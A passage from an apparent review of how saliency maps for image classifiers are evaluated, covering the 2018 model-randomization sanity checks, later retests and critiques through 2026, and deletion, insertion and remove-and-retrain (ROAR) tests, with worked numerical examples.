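The first gradient has its largest value at pixel 1, and the second at pixel 4. But both products mark only the two white pixels, with the same one larger in absolute value. The rank correlation between the products is 1 for absolute values and −1 for signed values.

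Adebayo and colleagues tested this explanation without a network. They took photographs from ImageNet, multiplied each one separately by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and compared the products. The products were similar even when the random numbers differed drastically. Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like noise, so multiplying an image by its gradient may mostly reproduce the image.

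*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) also supports this. It tested integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input. For images, only the version without this multiplication was sensitive to random weights.

A NIPS reviewer considered the surviving outline a side effect of treating zero as special, the same choice that makes black objects vanish from integrated gradients maps. The reviewer thought this choice was reasonable for digits, where zero means no ink, but not for photographs.

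Multiplication by the input also explains the results for a linear model. The model's gradient is its list of weights, so random weights turn the gradient map into white noise, and the gradient method passes the randomization test. Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies the same noise by the image, which produces a noisy copy of the image.

### How one convolutional layer finds edges

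The second cause does not require any multiplication by the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 × 3 filter *w*, which slides across a grey image *x*. A ReLU follows at every position, and the score is the sum of the results:

S = Σ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Let *aᵢⱼ* be 1 if the ReLU at row *i* and column *j* is active and 0 if it is not. Changing one pixel affects the filter's output at nine positions, so the chain rule gives

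∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ × wₖₗ, where *k* and *l* each run over −1, 0 and 1

The derivative is therefore the sum of the filter weights whose ReLUs are active. Pixel brightness affects it only by determining which ReLUs are active.

In a flat area of the image, the filter gives the same output everywhere, so the ReLUs there are either all active or all inactive. Every pixel well inside the area then has the same derivative, which is the sum of all nine weights if the ReLUs are active and zero if they are inactive. The derivative can change only where the pattern of active ReLUs changes, which in a simple image happens at edges. This is true of any filter, including a random one, so it doesn't depend on training.

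For example, suppose each of the filter's three rows is (−1, 0, 1). True convolution flips the filter before applying it, so the output at each position is the sum of the three pixels in the column to the left minus the sum of the three in the column to the right. Every row of the image is the same, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. The table shows eight columns from the middle of the image, with the edge between columns 4 and 5.

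| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU active (*a*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In column 4, the three pixels to the left are dark and the three to the right are bright, so the output is 0 − 3 = −3 and the ReLU is inactive, as it is in column 5. For this filter, the derivative is three times *a* in the column to the right minus three times *a* in the column to the left. In column 3, this is 3 × 0 − 3 × 1 = −3, and in column 6 it is 3 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 3. Away from the edge, the two values of *a* are equal, so the gradient is zero. The map is blank except in columns 3 to 6, at the edge, where the values are −3, −3, 3 and 3.

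The filter's output in the flat areas is exactly zero, where the ReLU has no derivative. The table follows Adebayo and colleagues' formula, which counts a ReLU with an input of zero as active. A small positive bias, such as 0.1, would make these ReLUs active without that convention and give the same gradient.

If the bright half were on the left instead, the output at the edge would be 3, every ReLU would be active, and the map would be blank. So a single filter of this kind detects edges in only one direction. But a real convolutional layer has dozens of filters, and random ones point in many directions, so together they can mark most of the edges in a photograph.

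The example also shows how a gradient map can outline objects and still pass the parameter randomization test. A different filter would give the pixels along an edge different values, so the ranking of the pixels could change a lot even though a person would see an outline in both maps.

It is less clear that the outline is a fault. A NIPS reviewer argued that a network with one convolutional layer is essentially a combination of edge detection and pooling, so edges may be the correct explanation of what it does. In the example with the small bias added, the pixels in the four columns are indeed the only ones where a slight change would alter the score. Another reviewer called the analysis "hand wavy", and Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks.

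Even before training, the arrangement of a convolutional network's layers evidently preserves a lot of useful information about an image. The workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* cites an experiment in which researchers trained only a simple classifier on the features from a convolutional network with random weights. The resulting model misclassified just 2% of MNIST test digits.

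For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map could ignore the weights and still convey something about the architecture. They recommend using such a map only when knowing the architecture is enough for the task. It is not enough for finding out why a particular trained network made a mistake.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks places where an image's brightness changes sharply. It uses no training data and no classifier, so it would fail both randomization tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps of the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar. They also multiplied photographs by their edge maps, which sets everything except the edges to zero. The results looked much like the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

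The comparison with an edge detector shows the risk of judging saliency maps by eye. The edges of a bird lie on the bird, so the detector appears to highlight the right object when the label is "junco". A viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will take the picture as confirmation, even though the detector doesn't use the network.

The resemblance to edge maps is weaker evidence about any particular method. Reviewers for NIPS noted that the saliency maps were only somewhat similar to edge maps and included parts of the bird away from its edges. They also pointed out that networks do process edges, so a faithful map should often contain some. Evidence that a method merely detects edges would have to show that it marks them even when the network doesn't use them.

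A saliency map can look like the output of an edge detector and still depend heavily on the learned weights. Maps from SEAMS, a method introduced in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), are an example. SEAMS searches for a set of pixels that is enough to preserve a network's output. Using 100 ImageNet photographs, the paper compares maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after full randomization. The average correlation was 0.278. When the maps were converted to regions with definite boundaries, the overlap was only 4.2% of the total area the two regions covered.

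### What it means to pass

Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a way to rule methods out for certain tasks. Their paper covers mainly gradient-based methods and two kinds of randomization. They describe it as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". One reviewer had asked them to recommend which methods to use, but they don't do so in the published conclusion.

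A method can pass both tests without explaining anything. Suppose a program used the network's weights as the starting point for a random number generator and displayed the resulting noise as a map. Any change to the weights would produce completely different noise, so the program would pass both tests. Sarpong and Commey accordingly call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Adebayo, in a talk also called *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, says that they show only whether a method is invariant, and leaves open how to choose among the methods that pass.

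The tests also do not measure whether people can use a map to find a fault. Adebayo later asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a classifier of ten dog breeds. Each person saw photographs with the predicted breed and a gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients map, and rated whether the classifier was ready to sell. In some cases the network had random weights in its top layer or top half, which cut its accuracy from 91% to less than 10%. The participants judged the classifiers mainly by whether the predicted breeds were right, and made little use of the maps. Even the gradient, which passes the randomization tests, gave them little help in recognising a broken network.

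The parameter randomization test has become a routine check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity and describes versions that randomize the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. The test's conclusions about particular methods are more contested. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), for example, argue that the choice of image tasks confounded the original results.

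## What the randomization test does and does not prove: retests from 2018 to 2026

Everyone in the dispute over the 2018 experiments agrees that a map should change when the network's learned weights do, but critics have questioned how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps, which images they used, and which layers they randomized first. Several researchers have also run modified versions of the test, most recently in 2026.

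### Absolute values and black pixels

The first reply, *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), appeared in June 2018, before the full paper. It responded to the earlier workshop paper, which had found that integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits kept a rank correlation of nearly 1 with the originals as the weights became random. Sundararajan and Taly, who had both helped to develop integrated gradients, traced the high correlation to the workshop paper's decisions to rank absolute values and to include the black pixels.

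With a black baseline, a black pixel's attribution is exactly zero for any network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. When the attributions are converted to absolute values, these zeros are the lowest values in both maps, so the two rankings agree about most of the image even if the remaining pixels are in an unrelated order. Sundararajan and Taly simulated this with pairs of random lists of 784 positive numbers, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. When half of the positions were set to zero in both lists, the rank correlation was above 0.8.

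A short calculation gives the size of the effect. If a share *q* of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest are in unrelated orders, the rank correlation is about

3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

This is 0.86 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.98 when *q* is 0.8. Any two networks would therefore appear to give almost the same map of a digit.

Keeping the signs removes the effect, because the zeros then rank between the negative and positive values. Across 50 digits, the correlation between signed maps fell to 0 as the weights became random.

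Sundararajan and Taly also kept the absolute values but left out the black pixels. The correlation with the original maps dropped sharply when the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. They suspected that the remaining correlation came from the digit itself, since integrated gradients multiplies each average derivative by the pixel's value. To check, they multiplied digits by random numbers and found an average correlation of 0.424 between the products. Once the output layer is random, then, the maps are about as similar to the originals as they would be if the average derivatives were replaced with random numbers.

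They also redrew the maps with positive and negative values in separate channels. In the maps from the trained network, whole strokes of a digit had the same sign. As the weights became random, parts of an "8" switched from positive to negative and the strokes broke up. The sum of each map's values also shrank, because the network no longer gave the digit a high score. An ordinary heatmap hides this decline because it scales every map to the same range.

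The reply is right about the correlation of nearly 1, and the full paper reports signed results alongside absolute ones. But the reply covers only one method on one dataset. Few pixels in a photograph exactly match the baseline, so shared zeros cannot explain why the outline of the junco survived in the ImageNet maps. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, and that it is unclear how viewers interpret the differences. They say that the workshop paper did not show the maps to be untrustworthy, but that they have not shown the maps to be trustworthy either.

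For photographs, the more important cause is the multiplication by the input. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* ran the cascading test on an Inception network with and without this step. Without the multiplication, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and randomized maps was almost half as high. The rank correlation fell to near zero in both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized. The usual form of integrated gradients can therefore pass on one measure and fail on another, for the same network and the same photograph. The experiment used only ten images.

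The result also depends on the type of data. For a language model that labels sentences as positive or negative, integrated gradients maps changed clearly under randomization, with or without multiplication by the input. Each word enters the model as a long list of numbers, and the map adds up their contributions. The positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so little of the input's own pattern remains.

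### Images with only one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images in the 2018 experiments could make a good method fail the randomization test. An image of a handwritten digit has only one object to highlight. A correct map from a trained network would mark the digit, but a random network may preserve enough of the image for its map to mark the digit as well. Similar maps would then not be evidence against the method. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object near the centre.

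In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over several tasks. For an image *x*, the effect of training on the map is

sum over tasks *t* of P(t | x) × (map from the network trained on *t* − map from a random network)

Here P(t | x) is the probability that the image comes from task *t*. An ordinary handwritten digit can belong to more than one task. In one experiment, Yona and Greenfeld took half of the digits, cut off their bottom halves, and trained a network to tell complete digits from cut ones. For complete digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

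Their other experiments used images with two objects. In the simpler one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object that determined the answer.

For photographs, they divided ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five. Each image paired an object from the first group, such as an espresso, with one from the second, such as a baboon, in random positions. The correct label was always the object from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet on these pairs until it classified about 77% of the test images correctly.

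Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation then passed the test. In the example maps from the retrained network, only the espresso stood out, while a random network and the network without the extra training gave maps that marked both objects. The methods passed because the maps could now change visibly with these images. Training teaches the network to ignore the baboon, which a random network does not do.

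Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but no similarity scores, so it is hard to tell how consistent the effect is. The examples still refute the strongest claim against guided backpropagation, that its maps never depend on what the network has learned. They do not show that the maps depend on the upper layers, because the networks they compare can differ in every layer, and in the corrected 2018 result guided maps already changed when the lower layers did. The maps may have changed because the extra training weakened the early filters' response to baboons.

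The original failures also matter because people use these maps on ordinary photographs and medical scans, where the object often fills most of the image. A map that changes only when the network switches to a different object will not reveal a switch from one feature to another within the same object. Yona and Greenfeld instead think that a carefully designed version of the test is so easy to pass that it can't separate the existing methods, and they suggest using specially made images to choose a method for each task.

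### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between the results of two kinds of test. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they ranked each image's regions by their map values, replaced the top 30 one by one with patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how fast the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation did worse than all three in the randomization test.

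Part of their explanation concerns the similarity measures. The second factor in the SSIM formula, which compares the patterns in two windows, is

(2s₁₂ + d) / (v₁ + v₂ + d)

If the covariance, *s₁₂*, cannot be negative, the factor is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is on average for two maps of unrelated noise. The other factor is never greater than 1, so the SSIM of such maps is at most d/(v₁ + v₂ + d).

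For example, let both variances, *v₁* and *v₂*, be 0.1 and let the constant *d* be 0.001. Two windows of unrelated noise then have an SSIM of at most 0.005. If a method's map keeps half of its pattern after randomization, the covariance is 0.05 and the factor is 0.50. The noise gets the better score, although it contains no information about either network. If the covariance can be negative, noise may not be the exact optimum, but its score is still very low.

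Other measures have the same problem. Unrelated maps have a rank correlation of zero. If two normalized maps are unrelated and their values average zero, the average squared difference between them is about 2. The gradient and integrated gradients came close to that value in Binder and colleagues' experiments. Since gradient maps of ReLU networks are speckled, a low similarity after randomization could come from the new weights or from the speckle.

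This objection casts more doubt on the passing results than on the failing ones. Noise could explain why the gradient passed, but not why guided backpropagation maps stayed so similar.

The blur test is also only limited evidence for guided backpropagation. Blurring changes an image most where there is fine detail, which is what guided backpropagation marks, so an edge detector might have done well too. Binder and colleagues did not include one in the comparison. They acknowledge the usual problems with replacing image regions, but prefer such tests because they are at least run on the trained network, while the randomization test relies on a network that nobody would use.

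### How much should a map change?

To defend the methods that failed, Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should often stay partly the same. Partway through the cascading test, the network is a trained lower part, φ, followed by a random upper part, *g*:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

If φ does not depend on a pixel, the output cannot depend on it either, whatever *g* is, so the pixel should get zero importance both before and after the randomization.

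Binder and colleagues illustrate this with a VGG-16. They kept the layers up to layer 12, randomized the later layers five separate times, and made LRP maps. In photographs of people fishing and playing golf, the faces, the outline of the fish, the golf ball and the hole stood out both before and after randomization, while the lake and the grass did not. Maps of the activity at layer 12 already showed much the same pattern. The argument is exact only for pixels that have no effect on φ. For other pixels, it shows only that some similarity is likely.

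They also prove that strong activations tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron receives some large inputs and some small ones, and every large input is at least *K* times as large as every small one. All the weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large inputs add a positive amount in total, the probability that the small ones add at least as much is no more than

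1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π, where γ = √(number of small inputs / number of large inputs)

With equal numbers of small and large inputs and *K* = 10, the probability is about 3%. With a hundred times as many small inputs as large ones, it rises to 25%. Binder and colleagues used activations from three trained networks to estimate that the probability is usually low. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers are therefore likely to stand out in a faithful map even when the upper layers are random. The theorem covers a single neuron, and the evidence for whole networks comes from example maps.

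A simpler argument is that randomizing one layer of a residual network does not affect the part of the signal that travels around that layer through the skip connection. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the output of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. They split the map by path and found that the part from the skip connection stayed almost the same, while the weaker part from the random layer changed a lot. Since the output had changed little, a similar map was correct.

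This is a strong objection to the single-layer test on residual networks. It is less convincing for the cascading test, where the output layer is random from the start, so the network can no longer recognise anything. The network's output may still depend on the golf ball and the fish, so a map that marks them can be accurate. But a person who sees a heatmap for "junco" wants to know why the network chose that class over the others, and a map that looks the same with a random output layer cannot show this. Binder and colleagues also do not say how much similarity to expect, so we cannot use their theory to distinguish a faithful map that changes little from an unfaithful one.

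They suggest starting at the input instead, because random early layers destroy the strong activations that later layers depend on. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried both orders on a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18. Randomizing a single layer at either end reduced accuracy to about 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. But every method's maps changed more when randomization started at the input. The difference was especially clear for guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule of LRP, whose maps had hardly changed when randomization started at the output. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

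Randomizing the layers from the input upward ensures that the whole calculation changes, but unlike randomizing from the output downward, it cannot detect when a method is independent of the upper layers. Guided backpropagation depends on the lower layers, so its map changes as soon as they are randomized, and its dependence on the upper layers remains untested.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues also designed two new versions of the test. The smoothed version deals with noise by averaging the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before the comparison. Using more than 50 copies changed the results little.

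Smoothing made the maps from before and after randomization much more similar for the gradient and SmoothGrad, but changed their similarity little for guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule, as Binder and colleagues' argument implies. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the ResNet-18.

These reductions are small, about 10% and 8%. If noise had caused most of the difference between methods, averaging should have closed much more of the gap. Averaging may leave some noise, but most of the gap probably has another cause. Hedström and colleagues also point out that the smoothed test no longer evaluates the map a user would see. For the gradient, it evaluates something close to SmoothGrad.

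The other version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complicated each map is and records the relative increase after all the weights become random:

score = (entropy of randomized map − entropy of original map) / entropy of original map

To compute the entropy, Hedström and colleagues sort the map's values into 100 bins. If *pᵢ* is the share of pixels in bin *i*, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when all the pixels fall into one bin and highest when they are spread evenly across all the bins. For example, if 90% of the pixels are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the score is about 1.1. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of it should be less ordered. The test needs only two maps per image, so it takes little compute.

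But the entropy depends only on how many pixels have each value, not on where they are. If randomization moved the highlight from a dog to the sky without altering its values, the score would be zero even though the map had changed completely. Nor has anyone proved that a faithful map of a random network has to be more complicated.

Hedström and colleagues applied the entropy test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. As a control, they included maps of random numbers, which should come last. The random maps ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or ε-LRP ranked below them by small margins.

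They then measured how reliable the tests themselves were. A reliable test should give similar scores and rankings after a slight change to the image or network, and different ones after a drastic change. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 settings. One of the new versions did better in every setting, but often by less than the variation between repeated runs, and the best score was 0.74. The new versions are therefore modest improvements, and when one disagrees with the original about a saliency method, either could be wrong.

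### Results from 2026

The original problem persists in newer networks. *Playing the network backward* randomized all the layers of several networks and compared the resulting maps with the originals. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, maps from a version of LRP's αβ rule adapted to transformers had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of all the methods. The correlation between outlines, measured by the HOG method from 2018, was 0.469. For a VGG-16, the ε rule's maps had a rank correlation of 0.341 and an outline correlation of 0.457. Unrelated noise would give values near zero on both measures.

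The ε result fits the earlier explanation. The ε rule is nearly the same as gradient × input in a ReLU network, so the photograph itself can supply much of the similarity. The cause is harder to identify in the transformer, because its attention layers also help determine how relevance spreads over the image.

*Playing the network backward* also shows that very different calculations can produce similar maps. It treats LRP as a set of paths from the output back to the pixels, each with a probability, and compares the paths of two networks by the Hellinger distance:

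H = √(1 − Σ √(p × q))

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two networks give to the same path, and the sum is over all paths. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no path in common. Suppose one network sends all its relevance to a pixel through neuron A, and another sends it to the same pixel through neuron B. The distance is 1, but the maps are identical because a map shows only where the paths end.

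When the networks were randomized from the output downwards, this distance rose at the first random layer and levelled off near the value for a fully random network. Its rank correlation with how similar the maps looked for a given image was at most 0.19 in absolute value. The paper concludes that the backward calculation does depend on the weights but that this information is lost when the paths are summed into a map, and it accepts that the maps themselves still fail the randomization test.

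The distance helps locate the problem, but a large value does not show that a method describes what the network has learned. Two separately trained networks could recognise the same features through different neurons and still have a distance close to 1. People who use heatmaps see only the pixels, so sensitivity along the paths helps them only if it shows in the map.

Guided backpropagation still scores well in other comparisons from 2026 that use different criteria. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, tested many methods on a VGG-16. Guided backpropagation placed 63% of its attribution on the labelled object, compared with 55% for integrated gradients. It also did better on selectivity, a measure based on removing image regions (3.28 against 4.84; lower is better). But Zimmermann and Loho chose the best layer for guided backpropagation and had no such choice for integrated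 gradients. A random map also beat integrated gradients on selectivity, scoring 3.57, so the measure probably doesn't reflect faithfulness alone.

Reviews tend to reduce these results to a single mark for each method. The table shows the marks that Sarpong and Commey gave in 2026.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | pass | pass |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | pass | pass |
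| DeepLIFT, ε-LRP and HiResCAM | pass | no mark |
| Grad-CAM | partial | no mark |
| Deconvolutional network | fail | no mark |
| Guided backpropagation | fail | fail |

Sarpong and Commey base these marks on earlier work, citing the 2018 paper for nearly all of them, so the table leaves out most of the later retests. Some of the marks are also too simple. Integrated gradients gets a plain pass, although its absolute-value maps of photographs kept their outlines after randomization in 2018. ε-LRP also gets a pass, which is hard to reconcile with how similar its maps stayed on the VGG-16 in 2026. Sarpong and Commey caution that the results depend on the software, the network and the dataset, which one mark per method cannot show.

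### What is left of the 2018 finding

Binder and colleagues think the test is valid only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects a map. This avoids ranking methods by a score that rewards noise, but it makes the test very easy to pass. In Hedström and colleagues' study, the maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten passed, including guided backpropagation, though an edge detector would still fail. A stricter version would need an agreed threshold. This could be the difference between a method's maps for two separately trained networks, since randomizing a network's weights should change the maps more than retraining it does.

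Guided backpropagation's maps barely change with the chosen class, and Nie and colleagues' theory explains why they partly reconstruct the image. This case against the method does not depend on a threshold or on SSIM. The retests narrow the original claim, since the maps do respond to the lower layers and can show which of two objects a network has learned to use. But no retest shows that the maps reflect the upper layers, which distinguish between the classes. Guided backpropagation is therefore still a poor choice for finding out why a network assigned one label rather than another.

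For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the 2018 finding is mostly a warning about how to display the maps. Showing the signs of the values makes the effect of random weights easier to see. Leaving out the multiplication by the input also helps, but the values then measure average sensitivity instead of contribution, and they no longer add up to the change in score.

The gradient method's pass on the randomization test is less convincing than it seemed in 2018, because gradient maps are noisy enough to look different after almost any change to the network. But the smoothed test suggests that noise explains only a small part of the gradient method's advantage over guided backpropagation.

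## Removing the highlighted pixels: deletion tests and retraining

Deletion tests check whether the pixels a saliency map ranks highest matter to the trained network. They remove those pixels and measure how far the output falls, without changing the network. Researchers often use these tests to compare saliency methods, but Binder and colleagues found that the resulting rankings can conflict with those from randomization tests.

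### Deletion and insertion scores

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided images into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours, starting with the highest-ranked. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because the order of the unimportant regions matters little. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop in the output *f*:

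AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × Σ [f(original image) − f(image after k steps)], with *k* from 0 to *L*

Petsiuk and colleagues continue removing pixels until the whole image is gone, then report the area under the curve of the class probability, called the deletion score. A low score means that the probability fell early. The table shows five measurements for each of two invented maps of one photograph.

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score | AOPC |
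|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Map B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

We find the area by joining the points with straight lines, multiplying the width of each strip by its average height, and adding the results. For map A, this gives 0.25 × (0.55 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.20. Map A is better on both measures.

The insertion score reverses the process, starting from a blurred copy of the photograph and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues use blur for insertion because pieces of a photograph on a plain background can look like new objects. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. With a ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with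 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

The deletion and insertion scores depend on different properties of a map. In the earlier example, either of two white pixels is enough for the full output, and a third pixel has no effect. Suppose one map ranks both white pixels first, and another ranks the irrelevant pixel between them. Their deletion scores are 0.50 and 0.83 respectively, because the output falls only when both white pixels are gone. Their insertion scores are both 0.83, because the first white pixel restores the full output. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also reports that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion, and suggests that this is why RISE does so well on insertion.

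In the original comparison, on three sets of 5,040 photographs, LRP did best, the deconvolutional network came second and gradient maps came last. All five researchers had helped to develop LRP, though the test does not depend on LRP's rules. On one set, gradient maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues note that the network had learned from a different collection of photographs, so its derivatives may have been unreliable on this set. A gradient also describes small changes in a particular direction, while the test replaces whole regions with arbitrary colours.

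### Missing evidence or an unfamiliar image

Deleting pixels, like occluding them, may lower the output because the damaged image is unfamiliar, even if little evidence is gone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet test images fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. New networks trained on images damaged the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network could not use it.

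Without retraining, a deletion test can make a bad ranking of features look good. Hooker and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features were informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. A linear model's accuracy soon fell when they didn't retrain it, as if the order were good, but when they did, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones remained.

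Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy indicates a better method. Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five ResNet-50s for each setting. They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, after removing 90% of the pixels. The last two methods use the gradients of 15 noisy copies of each image.

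| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

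The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random here, except that guided backpropagation was slightly better than random on all three datasets when 10% of pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, applying it to the gradient left an accuracy of 65.02%, almost as high as with complete photographs.

Much of this poor performance probably comes from ranking pixels by signed values. A pixel with a large negative derivative affects the score as much as one with a large positive derivative, but it ranks at the bottom, so it remains after the top 90% are removed. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping only the highest-ranked 10%. For SmoothGrad on Birdsnap, this gave 64.64%, almost the same as keeping the lowest-ranked 10%, while keeping a random 10% gave 37.24%. Both ends of the ranking therefore contain useful pixels. When they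 squared the values before ranking, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. So the claim that these methods are no better than guessing does not apply to absolute-value maps like Simonyan and colleagues'.

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the derivatives from the noisy copies before averaging them. In the earlier example, the derivative is +3 or −3 equally often, so SmoothGrad gives 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give 9. The last two give the same value whenever the average derivative is zero, which helps to explain their similar results. Their large advantage over single squared maps is harder to explain. VarGrad gives zero where the derivative is large but constant, so its success is surprising if ROAR measures influence on the score. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects,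 while the others removed scattered pixels, but they left the explanation to future work.

### What retraining measures

Retraining produces a different network from the one the map describes. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the ordinary deletion test measures a particular model, while ROAR is more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. For the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow. Once the snow is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

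Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is different from the original and that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy. They test removing several fractions of the pixels because they expect accuracy to drop sharply once all copies of the evidence are gone. This works if the map ranks all the copies highly. But a faithful map of the snow classifier need not rank the animal highly, because that network does not use it.

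ROAR results also depend on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random rankings, neither of which uses the network, on CUB-200, another set of bird photographs. Accuracy was 62.0% after removing 90% of the pixels at random positions, but only 5.3% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so the scattered tenth that remains still gives a rough picture of the bird, while a rectangle can hide it completely. Maps that highlight compact areas therefore have an advantage even if they are wrong, which may partly explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did well.

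To test this on real maps, Song and colleagues blurred each map before using it to remove pixels. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three fractions of pixels removed, blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although many of the differences were small. A filter that replaced each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect. Grad-CAM had been slightly ahead of the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps brought the two level.

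The filters have no access to the network, so by the data processing inequality they cannot add information about it to a map. A better ROAR score therefore does not prove that a map contains more information about the network. The result also does not show that the blurred maps are worse explanations, because blurring may make a map more useful by bringing out a pattern that noise had hidden.

### ROAD: filling the gaps less visibly

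The gap left by the removed pixels can also make a good map score badly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task where the class is "left" or "right" depending on an object's position. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a gap where the object was. A retrained network can still classify the image from the gap's position, so its accuracy does not fall and the map looks bad.

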